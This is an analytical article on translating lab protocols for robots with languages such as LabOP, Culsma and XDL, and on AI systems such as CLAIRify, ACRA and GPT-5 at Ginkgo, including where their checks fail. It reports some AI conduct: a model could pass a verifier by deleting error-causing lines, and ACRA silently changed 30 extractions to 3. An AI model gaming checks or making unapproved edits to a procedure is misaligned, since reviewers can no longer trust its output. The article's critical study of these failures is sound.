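Bartley and colleagues argue that Autoprotocol and similar languages are too "low level". They say the amount of detail "often obscures understanding" and ties a protocol to one laboratory. Two of the paper's authors worked at Strateos, and one of those two also worked on the Amgen project, so the criticism comes partly from people who knew Autoprotocol well.

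One response is to use bigger commands. Emerald Cloud Lab's *SerialDilute* describes a single command for a whole series of dilutions, such as diluting a sample a thousandfold by moving 1 mL into 9 mL of water, mixing, and repeating twice more with fresh water. The disadvantage is that a bigger command leaves fewer decisions to the reader. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentCentrifuge*, for instance, describes a command that first moves samples to different tubes if the original ones don't fit the centrifuge.

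Bartley and colleagues took another approach with the Laboratory Open Protocol language (LabOP), which stores an experiment as a diagram-like model. Boxes represent the activities, and arrows show their order and the data that passes between them. Software can then turn the model into a "paper protocol" in ordinary English for a person at the bench, Autoprotocol for a cloud lab, or a script for an Opentrons robot.

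Their example is a calibration for plate readers, the instruments that measure how much light passes through each well. Someone puts water in four wells and a cloudy silica suspension in four others, then measures all eight. LabOP can refer to the four water wells as a group, whereas the Autoprotocol version must list each one. In the paper protocol, each material links to its entry in a chemical database, so a reader can check which product to buy.

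The software produces these texts by simulating a run and writing out each activity in the chosen format as it reaches it. For Autoprotocol, it has to unroll loops, so ten repeats of a step become ten sets of instructions. Branches are harder to handle. If a protocol calls for a second measurement when the first looks wrong, for example, the software may have to produce separate Autoprotocol files, and a person then checks the first result and decides which file to run next.

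A biologist could review and approve one page of English instead of hundreds of lines of JSON, but the robot doesn't run the English. A different part of the software translates the protocol model into each format, so an error in the Opentrons translation would not appear in the English version.

The two texts can also differ by design. The paper version of the calibration can call for "a 96-well plate", and a technician will find a suitable one. An Opentrons robot must be told the exact product, because plates from different manufacturers have slightly different shapes. LabOP searches the laboratory's stock for matching plates and, in the 2023 version, picks one arbitrarily. Any matching plate might do for this calibration, but in another experiment the choice could affect the result, so the reviewer would need to see it.

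Corrections also have to start in the model, because the conversion generally doesn't work in reverse. If a biologist fixes a volume in the Autoprotocol, the paper version will still have the old number until someone changes the model as well.

LabOP checks that a protocol is complete and consistent. For example, it can report that the first step isn't connected to the rest of the experiment. Bartley and colleagues write that developers could add a simulation to catch steps that overfill a container. They acknowledge that writing LabOP in Python isn't feasible for many experimental scientists, so the project includes a visual editor. According to the project's page, LabOP now also connects to several kinds of instrument.

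Bartley and colleagues showed that one model can produce all three texts for a very simple protocol. They did not test whether biologists find mistakes faster in the English page than in the JSON.

### Culsma: one text for the scientist and the machine

Culsma, a newer language from Petter Brodin's laboratory, avoids the separate paper version. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Culsma*, a preprint from May, write that a bench scientist can read and verify the same protocol that an automated system runs. This protocol dilutes some dye tenfold:

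```text
(Invented for illustration)
protocol DiluteDye {
    let dye = tube(label = "Blue dye", capacity = 1000uL,
        load = [buffer(code = "DYE", type = "food dye"):200uL]);
    let water = tube(label = "Water", capacity = 1000uL,
        load = [buffer(code = "WATER", type = "water"):900uL]);
    let mix = tube(label = "Mix", capacity = 500uL);
    mix << [dye:20uL, water:180uL];
    return mix;
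}
```

Each `let` line names a tube and gives its size and contents. The `<<` line moves 20 µL of dye and 180 µL of water into the empty tube. A biologist who had never seen Culsma could probably guess most of this, except the direction of the arrows and the purpose of `return`, which makes the mixed tube the protocol's result.

Culsma can also be very compact. Its manual page *Material Mutation and Transfer* shows how one line can put a different volume of the same liquid in each of several wells. The list must have one volume for each well, so leaving one out causes an error. Volumes also need units, so `dye:20` would not count as a measured transfer.

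Some small mistakes are still valid Culsma code. The line `mix << [dye];` omits the volume, so Culsma moves all 200 µL of the dye. If the source and destination are the same tube, Culsma accepts the line and does nothing. Both lines look harmless, so a reviewer has to know these rules as well as the biology.

The software offers some help by checking the protocol's meaning and units, making a plan, and tracking what each tube should contain as it runs the plan. For the dilution above, the final report should show 200 µL in the tube called Mix. A scientist could compare that with the written procedure, and would quickly notice if the report showed 380 µL because someone had forgotten the dye volume and written the water on a separate line.

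The report could also mislead a hurried reader. Culsma's *Artifacts* gives the output for a small example in which 5 µL of liquid moves between two tubes. The headline reads "completed successfully with no runtime errors", but this describes the software's record of the tubes, and a laboratory still has to move the liquid. Culsma's *Scope and Limitations* states that the first release did not claim to provide production-grade control of real devices, support all hardware, or predict contamination or whether a biological process will work.

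The main figure for Culsma's coverage comes from its developers' benchmark, in which version 1.0.9 covers all 173 steps from the source protocols, according to the software page. This is useful evidence that the language can express a range of real laboratory work. If the steps were a random sample, a perfect score would suggest that Culsma fails on less than about 1.7 per cent (3 ÷ 173) of steps in general.

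The tested steps probably weren't a random sample, though. The preprint's evaluation used version 1.0.7, so the developers already knew the test cases when they released 1.0.9 and could have extended the language to fit them. Coverage also measures only what the language can express when someone uses it well, not how often a language model would translate those steps correctly, whether a robot could carry them out, or how many planted mistakes a bench scientist would find. Chen and colleagues support their claims with a working implementation, which is better evidence that machines can process the protocols than that scientists can understand them.

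### Filling in a form at Ginkgo

A laboratory can also have the model design experiments without writing the protocols. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on six months of experiments that GPT-5 had designed for Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. After six rounds, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

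In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues explain that Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that controlled the robots. GPT-5 chose only what went into each well, and it submitted its choices as a JSON file in a fixed format, or schema. This resembles XDL's blueprints, where a user fills in the blanks of a template that somebody has already checked.

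Four Ginkgo employees wrote the schema using Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The schema checked that each plate had the right layout and controls, that each mixture appeared in enough wells, and that the laboratory stocked every reagent and could dispense the requested volume. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that these checks ran before any experiment, to stop designs that look plausible in text but that robots can't carry out. GPT-5 produced some designs like this, so the team generated twice as many as they needed.

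The team then chose among the valid designs. In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist, but the team could not establish that this scoring led to better choices. They used no scoring in the next two rounds, and in the last they graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. During the experiments, people mainly prepared and loaded reagents and supplies, although OpenAI notes that improving the protocols and handling the reagents still required human oversight.

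Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates in the six rounds, or about 0.4 per cent, but that counts only the flaws that somebody noticed after the run.

On the first plate, GPT-5 tried to change the required 2 µL of a basic buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells went over their 20 µL limit. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. On the second plate, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so each well received only glucose and ribose from the list of optional ingredients. Without the building blocks of RNA, the mixtures made no protein.

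The second mistake is a good argument for human review. A biochemist who saw "glucose and ribose" listed for every well would probably have stopped the plate in seconds. But reading all 29,527 different mixtures in the six rounds, at one minute each, would take 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks. A short summary of each plate, with a warning when a usual ingredient is missing, would be far more practical.

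A stricter schema could also have rejected that plate, but it might have rejected some of the best experiments too. The usual recipe includes four RNA building blocks. A rule requiring all four would have rejected the cheapest mixture GPT-5 found, which replaced one of them with guanine.

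## CLAIRify: using error messages to correct the model

CLAIRify, the University of Toronto system from the red cabbage experiment, sends rejected drafts back to the language model for correction, whereas Ginkgo's team made up for rejected designs by generating spare ones. CLAIRify's model also writes the whole protocol, which is more than GPT-5 did at Ginkgo.

### The loop

The loop that Skreta and colleagues designed runs as follows:

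1. The software builds a prompt with a description of XDL, the instruction to translate and, if the laboratory has limits, a list of the available equipment and reagents. The description covers every step the model may use, with its attributes and documentation.
2. The model writes a draft in XDL.
3. The verifier checks the draft and lists any errors.
4. If there are none, the loop ends and the protocol goes to the motion planner.
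5. Otherwise, the software sends the original prompt again, followed by the faulty draft, its errors and a request to fix them. The model writes a new draft, which goes back to the verifier.
6. If the model has not produced a valid draft after ten rounds, CLAIRify stops and reports a failure.

Suppose the instruction is to add 5 g of vinegar to a beaker and stir for 10 seconds, and to do this twice. The first draft below contains three mistakes of the kinds shown on the poster by Skreta and colleagues:

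```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Hardware>
  <Vessel id="beaker"/>
</Hardware>
<Reagents>
  <Reagent name="vinegar"/>
</Reagents>
<Procedure>
  <Repeat steps="2">
    <Add vessel="beaker1" reagent="vinegar" amount="5 g"/>
    <Stir vessel="beaker1" time="10 s"/>
  </Repeat>
</Procedure>
```

In the first round, the verifier reports that the hardware section can contain only `Component` tags and that `Repeat` has no `steps` attribute. The model changes `Vessel` to `Component` and `steps` to `repeats`. The verifier can now read the hardware list, so in the second round it reports that the procedure uses `beaker1` although the list contains only `beaker`. The model corrects the name in both lines, and the third draft passes.

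The model could also have added `beaker1` to the hardware list. The verifier would reject that if the laboratory had supplied an equipment list with only one beaker, but without such a list it would accept the nonexistent second beaker.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier checks five things:

- The file is well-formed XML, so a program can read its tags.
- Every step is one that XDL allows.
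- Each step has all its mandatory attributes.
- Any other attributes are ones that the step accepts.
- The procedure uses only hardware and reagents that the file declares and, if there are limits, only those the laboratory has.

Skreta and colleagues counted the errors CLAIRify caught in 108 procedures from *Organic Syntheses* and 40 simple tasks with edible household chemicals.

| Error | Research procedures | Kitchen tasks |
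|---|---|---|
| Mandatory attribute missing | 306 | 3 |
| Attribute not allowed | 174 | 26 |
| Wrong tag | 120 | 40 |
| Step does not exist | 21 | none listed |
| Hardware or reagent not declared | 15 | 47 |
| File not readable as XML | 6 | none listed |

Undeclared items are the most common error in the second column, mainly because the team set equipment limits only for the kitchen tasks. The totals are also higher than the number of separate mistakes. CLAIRify called the verifier an average of 1.15 times per kitchen task, or 46 times in all, so the verifier rejected only about six drafts. Each rejected draft had roughly 19 errors on average, probably because one wrong name can cause an error in every line that uses it.

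Still, a chemist reading the rejected drafts would have spent a lot of time on these 758 errors, and the loop removed that work and took almost no extra effort.

The verifier cannot check whether a translation is faithful, and it barely checks the values inside the attributes. When an instruction said to heat a solution at its boiling point until it turned white, the model wrote "boiling point" as the temperature and "until it becomes white" as the time. XDL needs numbers there, but the verifier accepted both phrases. It also accepted some kitchen protocols with no units on their measurements.

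Other mistakes look normal on the page. The model sometimes reused a vessel without washing it, which could contaminate the second step. The verifier missed this because each line was valid by itself and it did not track what the vessel had held.

The magnesium sulfate error is harder to spot. When chemists "dry" a solution over magnesium sulfate, the salt takes up traces of water and the solution stays liquid. The procedures that Skreta and colleagues used did this by passing the solution through a short cartridge of the salt. The model wrote a `Dry` step, the XDL operation that dried the alum crystals on the filter. The verifier accepted it because `Dry` is a real step. A hurried chemist might accept it too, since the original procedure uses the same word. Familiar names make XDL easy to read, but they also encourage readers to assume that each step has its usual laboratory meaning.

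The stopping rule also has a weakness, because the loop ends when there are no errors and the model can remove an error by deleting the line that caused it. Skreta and colleagues had to count protocols made up only of empty tags as failures, since these contain no steps that could trigger an error. They don't report how often the model deleted lines during repairs, but a reviewer who sees only the final draft would have no sign that a line had been deleted.

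### Results with GPT-3

CLAIRify used text-davinci-003, the most capable version of GPT-3 at the time. It produced a valid protocol for 105 of the 108 research procedures, compared with 92 for SynthReader, the Glasgow group's rule-based translator. CLAIRify called the verifier an average of 2.6 times per procedure.

CLAIRify also produced valid protocols for all 40 kitchen tasks. SynthReader produced none, probably because its rules were written for the style of published syntheses and the kitchen tasks used plain commands. An advantage of language models is that they can handle styles no one has written rules for.

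These figures measure only whether the software returned a usable file. They also leave out procedures of 1,000 characters or more, because GPT-3 could accept only a limited amount of text. They are badly out of date as a guide to what models can do now. The University of Toronto news item *CS researchers design CLAIRify framework to improve chemistry robotics planning* already mentions a plan to replace GPT-3 with GPT-4, and other researchers have since tested CLAIRify with GPT-4o.

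Ten chemists compared the quality of the two systems' protocols without knowing which system had written which. They preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and considered the other 20 about equal. SynthReader had produced nothing for 16 of the procedures, which may explain some of CLAIRify's wins, but even with 16 fewer wins CLAIRify would lead by 59 to 13. The chemists judged the first 20 procedures as a group and then about nine each individually, so most procedures had only one judge.

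Skreta and colleagues also tested how much the model needs to know about its mistakes. They used ten other research procedures and four versions of the repair prompt, each with a limit of ten rounds:

| What the repair prompt added | Procedures translated |
|---|---|
| The faulty XDL and a statement that it was wrong | 0% |
| The latest list of errors, without the XDL | 30% |
| All the lists of errors so far, without the XDL | 50% |
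| The faulty XDL and the latest list of errors | 100% |

A list of errors is of limited use without the draft. The model has no record of its earlier answer, so it has to start again and can make new mistakes while avoiding the listed ones. The draft without the error list was even less useful, although the prompt still contained all the rules of XDL.

The 100 per cent comes from only ten procedures, and a system that succeeds 74 per cent of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 tries. The 105 out of 108 is better evidence that the full prompt works.

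Skreta and colleagues also did not compare CLAIRify with sending the original prompt ten times, without feedback, and keeping the first draft that passed. The version that scored zero also had ten rounds, but it kept showing the model its own faulty draft, which may have led it to repeat the same mistakes. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of CLAIRify's success came from the error messages and how much from having several attempts and a reliable checker.

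### Missing steps and wrong ones

CLAIRify left out fewer actions than SynthReader but got more actions wrong, and the chemists still preferred its protocols by a wide margin. Skreta and colleagues infer that the chemists considered a missing action more serious than a wrong or ambiguous one, at least in these tasks.

One of their examples shows why. In the original procedure, a chemist cools a solution of m-CPBA, an oxidising agent, to 0 °C and then adds a solution of a second compound drop by drop. SynthReader reduced all of this to a single line, which added zero volume of the second compound and cut off part of its name. CLAIRify's version had six steps:

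1. Add 200 mg of m-CPBA to vessel V1.
2. Add 10 mL of dichloromethane, the solvent, to V1.
3. Hold V2 at 0 °C for 3 minutes.
4. Add 150 mg of the second compound to V2.
5. Add 10 mL of dichloromethane to V2.
6. Transfer the contents of V2 to V1.

This protocol is better, and Skreta and colleagues present it as a success, but it still has serious mistakes. Step 3 cools V2 while it is empty and leaves the oxidising agent in V1 at room temperature. The 3 minutes do not appear in the original, and the last step omits the instruction to add the solution drop by drop. Chemists often cool a mixture and add a reagent slowly to control the heat of a reaction, so a reviewer should stop this protocol before it reaches a robot.

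Their next example has a similar problem. The procedure adds the amino acid L-ornithine to a mixture of potassium hydroxide, water and another solvent. Skreta and colleagues write that CLAIRify correctly understood that it had to make the mixture first, but the protocol they print adds the ornithine first and the other three ingredients afterwards. The order may not matter much in this reaction, but the mistake is in the first of four short lines, in an example they chose to show what the system does well. People can miss mistakes even in a protocol that is easy to read.

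A reviewer therefore has to compare the texts in both directions. To find missing steps, the reviewer should go through the original and look for each operation in the protocol, because the protocol may make sense on its own even when a step is missing. To find wrong steps, the reviewer should go through the protocol and check each vessel, value and position in the sequence against the original. Both checks should be easier in XDL than in robot code, since one line of XDL usually corresponds to one operation, although this study didn't test that.

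The chemists' preferences are also a poor guide to which errors are most dangerous. They were choosing between two drafts, and a draft with one wrong line is quicker to repair than one missing a whole paragraph. Someone approving a run is concerned with the harm an error could cause. Leaving out a final rinse might make the product slightly impure, while cooling the wrong vessel could let a reaction overheat.

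### From valid XDL to a moving arm

A valid protocol still has to go through the motion planner, which treats each step as a goal. According to Yoshikawa and colleagues, the planner gets the list of expected objects from the protocol's hardware and reagents sections, and a camera locates them on the bench.

The planner works on one goal at a time. It first looks for a sequence of actions, assuming that the arm can make every grip and movement it needs, and then checks whether those grips and movements are possible. If they aren't, it tries another sequence. Once it has a workable plan, it updates its record of the bench and moves on to the next goal. If it can't find a plan for one of the goals before the time limit, it returns no plan for the experiment.

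Keeping a full beaker level makes this search harder because it rules out many arm positions. The team added an eighth joint to the standard seven, which raised the success rate for planning one movement that kept the beaker level from 84 to 97 per cent, and for two such movements in a row from 70 to 84 per cent.

The arm carried out only a few of the 40 kitchen tasks. Besides the cabbage experiments, it made lemonade by adding 15 g of lemon juice and sugar to 30 g of sparkling water. The team never intended to run the 108 research procedures, so no robot tested whether those protocols worked.

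They later used CLAIRify for two longer experiments. One measured how much salt, sugar or alum dissolves in water. The robot added about 10 g of water at a time, stirred, and used a camera to judge whether the liquid was still getting clearer. XDL could monitor only temperature and pH, so the team added cloudiness to the prompt's description of XDL, and the model used the new option correctly. A laboratory can therefore teach the model a new operation by documenting it in the prompt.

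| Substance | Robot's result (g per 100 g of water) | Published value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 33.2 | 35.8 | 7.2% |
| Sugar | 226.8 | 203.9 | 11.2% |
| Alum | 10.0 | 11.4 | 12.3% |

Yoshikawa and colleagues' results are reasonable for a robot that pours from a beaker. Most of the error comes from the size of each pour. If 20 g of water is too little and 30 g is enough, the robot can't tell where the true value lies between them. In the second experiment, the robot dissolved alum in hot water and obtained crystals as the solution cooled.

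Darvish, Skreta and colleagues (2024), in *Organa*, repeated these experiments with CLAIRify's successor. The cabbage test took six steps and just under 4 minutes, each solubility test took seven steps and about 26 minutes, and growing the crystals took eight steps and about 45 minutes. Organa plans a series of experiments and can run some steps in parallel, whereas CLAIRify could plan only one experiment at a time and had to run its steps in order. Organa also asks the user for help when something is ambiguous or a result looks wrong. For an instruction such as "until it becomes white", asking the chemist would be much more useful than another round with a verifier that accepts the phrase.

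### GPT-4 and a commercial reactor

The same approach can work with commercial equipment. In *Leveraging GPT-4 to transform chemistry from paper to practice*, Zhang, Guy and colleagues (2024) used it with the EasyMax, a Mettler Toledo reactor that controls stirring, temperature and liquid dosing. Its software can import experiments as XML files. Unlike XDL, this format is specific to that software, but its operations have similarly plain names, such as heat, stir and wait.

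On the ChatGPT website, the chemist first asks GPT-4 to look up the reagents, calculate the amounts and rewrite a published procedure as numbered steps. In a second prompt, the chemist provides a template of the reactor's XML and asks GPT-4 to convert the steps to that format. The chemist then puts the XML file in a folder. If the reactor's software finds a syntax error, it writes an error message to the same folder, and the chemist pastes the message into the chat.

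The reactor's own software therefore acts as the verifier, and a person passes its error messages to the model. This usually worked, but Zhang and colleagues found a missing `>` at the end of a tag easier to correct by hand in a text editor.

The researchers ran three published reactions using the imported files unchanged, and laboratory analysis confirmed the products. The reactor dosed the solvents, but a person added the other reagents when an on-screen message appeared. This gave the person another chance to notice something odd, such as an unexpectedly large amount of powder.

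A fourth procedure, which they used only to test the translation, showed what the error messages miss. In all ten conversations, GPT-4 gave the wrong molar mass for one of the reagents. It then used the correct formula:

mass = number of moles × molar mass

The compound's molar mass is about 199 g/mol, so 0.01 mol weighs 1.99 g. If the model used 219 instead, it would specify 2.19 g, even though the rest of the calculation would be correct. Either number would be valid input for the reactor's software. Asking GPT-4 to search for the molar mass, or giving it the chemical formula, fixed the problem, but someone had to notice the error first.

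The first prompt makes this easier to discover because it produces a readable list with the calculated amounts before GPT-4 writes any XML. A chemist can compare the molar mass with the label on the bottle. The XML shows only a mass, so the chemist would have to repeat the calculation to check it.

The fourth procedure, at 18 operations, was also long enough for GPT-4 to drop steps or stop before the end. Zhang and colleagues recommend a maximum of about 120 words or 15 steps. That limit reflects the GPT-4 of 2024, but their method for recovering missing steps is still relevant. Asking for the full procedure often worked, but the chemist first had to notice that steps were missing.

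## Checking meaning and hardware fit: the Chemputer reaction agents

When GPT-4 dropped a step from a procedure for the EasyMax reactor, a chemist had to catch the omission. The Glasgow group now uses a second language model for this check. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes ACRA (Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents), software that finds the syntheses in a published paper, translates them into XDL and can run them on a robot. Each translation goes through three automatic checks. One compares the XDL with the written procedure to try to test whether the translation is faithful, which CLAIRify's verifier does not attempt.

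The article appeared in *Communications Chemistry*, although Manufacturing Chemist's *Chemify founder publishes three papers validating Chemputation platform for automated drug discovery* (2026) gives the journal as "Nature Communications Chemistry". Cronin runs Chemify, a company that builds on this research. The Manufacturing Chemist report also says that ACRA corrects procedures so that robots can use them safely, but the article's main results show how many procedures passed the software's own checks, not whether they were safe.

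### From a paper to a cleaned procedure

ACRA divides the work among several agents, each a language model with instructions for one job. The first agent reads the paper and its supporting information in pieces of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. It collects the procedures, chemical names, abbreviations, purification details and measurements in one structured record. Chemists often describe a reaction briefly in the main article and put the details in a separate document, so a translator that saw only one passage would miss a lot.

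A second agent sorts the procedures into three groups. Executable procedures have enough information to run, general ones are templates for a family of reactions, and incomplete ones lack something essential.

| Source | Procedures found | Executable | General | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten research papers | 717 | 427 | 89 | 201 |
| A PhD thesis | 117 | 93 | 6 | 18 |
| A German script for a student practical | 57 | 48 | 2 | 7 |

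Pagel and colleagues checked the sorting of 39 procedures by hand and report that it was 67.5 per cent accurate. (No whole number out of 39 gives that percentage, but 27 out of 40 does.) Three quarters of the sorting mistakes came from unclear references to chemicals or to general instructions elsewhere in the paper.

Which way the agent errs matters more than how often it errs. If it calls a complete procedure incomplete, the laboratory loses a chance to run it. If it calls an incomplete procedure executable, the next agent has to fill the gaps, and the finished XDL may look no different from one translated from a complete procedure.

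The second agent also cleans up the procedures. It looks up systematic names and molar masses in PubChem, a public chemical database, and boiling points in a list of solvents. This should prevent errors like the wrong molar mass in the EasyMax test.

For vague wording, the agent searches a database of explanations that the team started by annotating five procedures. The software turns each sentence into a list of 2,048 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picks the closest match:

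similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Sentences with a high score resemble each other, but the chemistry they describe may still differ. For example, "stir overnight at room temperature" and "stir overnight at reflux" would probably have a high score.

ACRA can also send questions to an expert chemist, and it saves the answers for later procedures. If the chemist says that "overnight" means 16 hours in one reaction, that answer could affect how long another reaction runs.

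### Three checks in a row

The translating agent receives the cleaned procedure, the XDL documentation, and the five most similar procedures that ACRA has already translated, each with its XDL. It lists the chemicals and what each is for, breaks the procedure into steps, translates them one at a time, and joins the results. Suppose the procedure says to dissolve 2 g of benzoic acid in 50 mL of hot water, cool the solution to 5 °C and filter off the crystals. A first draft might be:

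```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Add vessel="filter" reagent="benzoic acid" amount="2 g"/>
<Add vessel="filter" reagent="water" amount="50 mL"/>
<HeatChill vessel="filter" temp="95" time="10 min"/>
<Filter vessel="filter"/>
```

A parser first checks the protocol against the rules of XDL, much as CLAIRify's verifier does. It also checks units, so it would report that the temperature has no unit. Pagel and colleagues changed the standard XDL software to report every syntax error at once, so the model can fix them together in fewer rounds.

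In the second check, another agent compares the XDL with the written procedure and lists the differences. This critic should flag that the draft never cools the solution, so the acid would stay dissolved and run through the filter. The parser would accept the draft even without a cooling step, once the temperature had a unit.

The third check maps the protocol onto a particular robot and simulates the run to catch temperatures and stirring speeds outside the equipment's range. Gahler and colleagues explain that XDL's simulation mode runs entirely in Python, so it can compare a command with a recorded limit but cannot detect physical problems such as benzoic acid clogging the filter.

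As in CLAIRify, errors from any of the checks go back to the model for correction, but ACRA allows six rounds instead of ten.

The checks can conflict. If the robot's chiller reaches only 10 °C, the simulation will reject a step at 5 °C. The model can change the temperature to 10 °C, but then the protocol no longer matches the procedure. A chemist would probably accept that change here, with a slightly smaller yield of crystals. For a reaction that overheats easily, the same change could be dangerous, so a chemist should decide.

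Pagel and colleagues included the critic because, as they acknowledge, checking the syntax and simulating the run cannot guarantee a complete or accurate translation. The Cronin Group's less careful news item about the project says that correction and simulated execution ensured accurate translation.

### What it means to pass

The main test used 150 procedures from the research set that Skreta and colleagues assembled for CLAIRify. ACRA produced valid XDL for 149 of them (99.33 per cent), and 142 (94.67 per cent) passed all three checks within six rounds. Seven procedures therefore had valid XDL that failed a later check, and a system that checked only syntax would have sent them to the robot.

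The 150 procedures were three separate samples of 50. Skreta and colleagues' set contains only 108 procedures, so some must have appeared more than once. If no sample repeated a procedure, the expected number of different procedures is 108 × (1 − (58/108)³), or about 91. The test is still a reasonable size, but it is less varied than a test of 150 different procedures.

A bigger problem is that success was measured by the software's own checks. A procedure counted as a success once the critic and the simulation reported no more errors, so one with a missing wash that the critic overlooked would be included in the 94.67 per cent. Some of the failures may also have been good translations that the critic wrongly rejected.

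Pagel and colleagues checked a smaller set of eight translations by hand. They report that ACRA did better than earlier software and that removing the critic made the translations worse, which is more direct evidence that the critic helps. However, eight procedures are too few to show how often a serious error gets through, since even eight perfect translations would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31 per cent.

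They also tested how much ACRA depended on its stored examples and chemical data, using 75 procedures in each run:

| What ACRA could use | Valid XDL | Failed a later check |
|---|---|---|
| All databases, starting with 62 earlier translations | 100% | 6.7% |
| The same, but starting with no earlier translations | 100% | 9.3% |
| No database of translations | 100% | 10.7% |
| No databases or outside chemical data | 98.7% | 14.7% |

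The failures rise in the expected order, but the numbers are small. Five procedures failed in the first row and 11 in the last, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The databases probably help, but this experiment can't show how much.

Stored examples can also spread mistakes. When a translation passes the checks, ACRA adds it to the database, and running it on a robot first is optional. An error that the critic misses can then serve as an example for later translations.

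All of these results come from GPT-4o, and much stronger models are now available. In the same study, two open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters produced no valid XDL, but that result is just as dated. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the checks would still have gaps.

One of those gaps appeared when the team removed the databases. ACRA produced a protocol that passed all three checks but had too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution. Methanol boils at about 65 °C. Suppose the protocol said 100 °C:

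- The parser would accept it, because 100 °C is a number with a proper unit.
- The critic would find a heating step where the procedure says "reflux", and the procedure gives no temperature to compare it with.
- The simulation would accept it if the heater can reach 100 °C.

The checks all worked correctly, but none of them tests whether a temperature suits the solvent. Pagel and colleagues use the case to argue for giving the model chemical data, and a table of boiling points solves this problem. But the next error may involve a value that nobody has put in a table, such as the temperature at which a product starts to decompose.

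A chemist could also catch this error by reading the XDL, which gives the solvent and the temperature a few lines apart. Most chemists know methanol's approximate boiling point. In the Chemputer's low-level commands, the solvent might appear only as a flask and a valve position.

*Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, made a stronger claim. Its abstract said that XDL makes the approach safe because "hallucinations will not be chemputable", meaning that a robot using XDL could not carry out something a language model had made up. That is true of an invented step or an undeclared reagent, but the reflux temperature was also made up, and it passed. The 2026 abstract leaves the sentence out.

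### Six syntheses on two robots

ACRA's protocols went to real robots in six cases, four on a Chemputer and two on an Opentrons OT-2.

| Target | Source | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A p-toluenesulfonate | English procedure | Chemputer | Product obtained |
| 2-Methyl-2-(3-oxopentyl)-1,3-cyclohexanedione | English procedure | Chemputer | Product obtained |
| 3-Methoxy-3-oxopropanoic acid | German procedure | Chemputer | Product obtained |
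| Methyl 4,6-O-benzylidene-α-D-glucopyranoside, a sugar derivative | Full research article | Chemputer | No reaction detected |
| 4-(4-Nitrophenyl)morpholine | Synthetic procedure | OT-2 | Good yield |
| A caffeic acid derivative | Synthetic procedure | OT-2 | Good yield |

For the OT-2, the team gave the model documentation for only the few XDL steps this robot supports, and did not need to rewrite the translator. The yields are for crude products, before full purification, whose purity the team checked by nuclear magnetic resonance.

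The five successes show that ACRA's protocols can work on a bench, even with approximations such as a ten-minute transfer in place of dropwise addition. They are weaker evidence that the translations were faithful. In the German procedure, for example, the chemist lifts the flask halfway out of a 65 °C oil bath. The robot could not do that, so ACRA lowered the temperature to 50 °C. The synthesis worked, but a reaction can succeed despite many departures from its recipe, so a good yield doesn't show which ones the software made.

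The sugar derivative was the only compound whose synthesis ACRA took directly from a full research article. ACRA found five procedures in the article and correctly labelled two as general and three as executable. The team ran one of the three and detected no conversion of the starting materials. A chemist then followed the published text closely with different equipment, and that failed too. Pagel and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce the reaction from the published description without substantial changes. The published text may omit a detail that matters, so a failure in one laboratory doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

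### Thirty extractions become three

The published procedure for the sugar derivative lists 30 extractions with 20 mL of ethyl acetate. In an extraction, the chemist shakes a watery mixture with a solvent that doesn't mix with it, lets the layers separate, and keeps the layer containing the product. Thirty rounds would be very unusual, since three are common. ACRA changed the number to 3 without being told to, and Pagel and colleagues attribute the change to the context of the paper and to earlier translations.

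It was probably a correction, since a typing error is by far the simplest explanation. The original article describes its work-up, which includes the extraction, as easy, and thirty extractions with 600 mL of solvent would not be easy.

It is not the only possible one, however. If the watery layer and the solvent have equal volumes, the fraction of product left behind is:

fraction left = (1 ÷ (1 + K))ⁿ

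K is the product's concentration in the solvent divided by its concentration in the water once the two have settled, and n is the number of extractions. If K is 1, three extractions leave 12.5 per cent behind and there is little reason to do many more. If K is 0.1, because the product dissolves much better in water, three extractions leave 75 per cent behind and thirty leave about 6 per cent. Sugars generally dissolve better in water. This one has groups attached that make it less soluble in water, so a K as low as 0.1 is unlikely, but a chemist could look K up or measure it before changing the number of extractions.

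The experiment didn't settle the question because the reaction that precedes the extraction had not happened. There was no product to extract, however many times the step was repeated.

The main text of the article also doesn't mention anyone approving the new number before the run. That is awkward because the system is meant to verify published procedures, and a successful synthesis would have verified a version that nobody had published. The synthesis failed, and the team says the chemist repeated it to rule out the edit as the cause.

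Someone reading only the XDL would almost certainly miss the change. The relevant line might look like this:

```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Separate vessel="separator" purpose="extract"
          solvent="ethyl acetate" solvent_volume="20 mL"
          n_separations="3"/>
```

ACRA's edited number is what a chemist expects to see. A faithful translation would have kept the 30, and an alert reviewer would have noticed it and gone back to the paper. The edit removed the one sign that something in the source needed attention. A reviewer with the original text alongside can find the difference in seconds, provided they compare the numbers and don't just check that there is an extraction step.

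The critic should have caught the error too, since its job is to list differences between the procedure and the XDL. Either it missed that 30 had become 3, or an earlier agent had already changed the text it used for comparison. Pagel and colleagues don't say which. A laboratory using such a system would want the critic to compare the XDL with the original procedure, because a mistake made during cleaning would otherwise appear in both texts.

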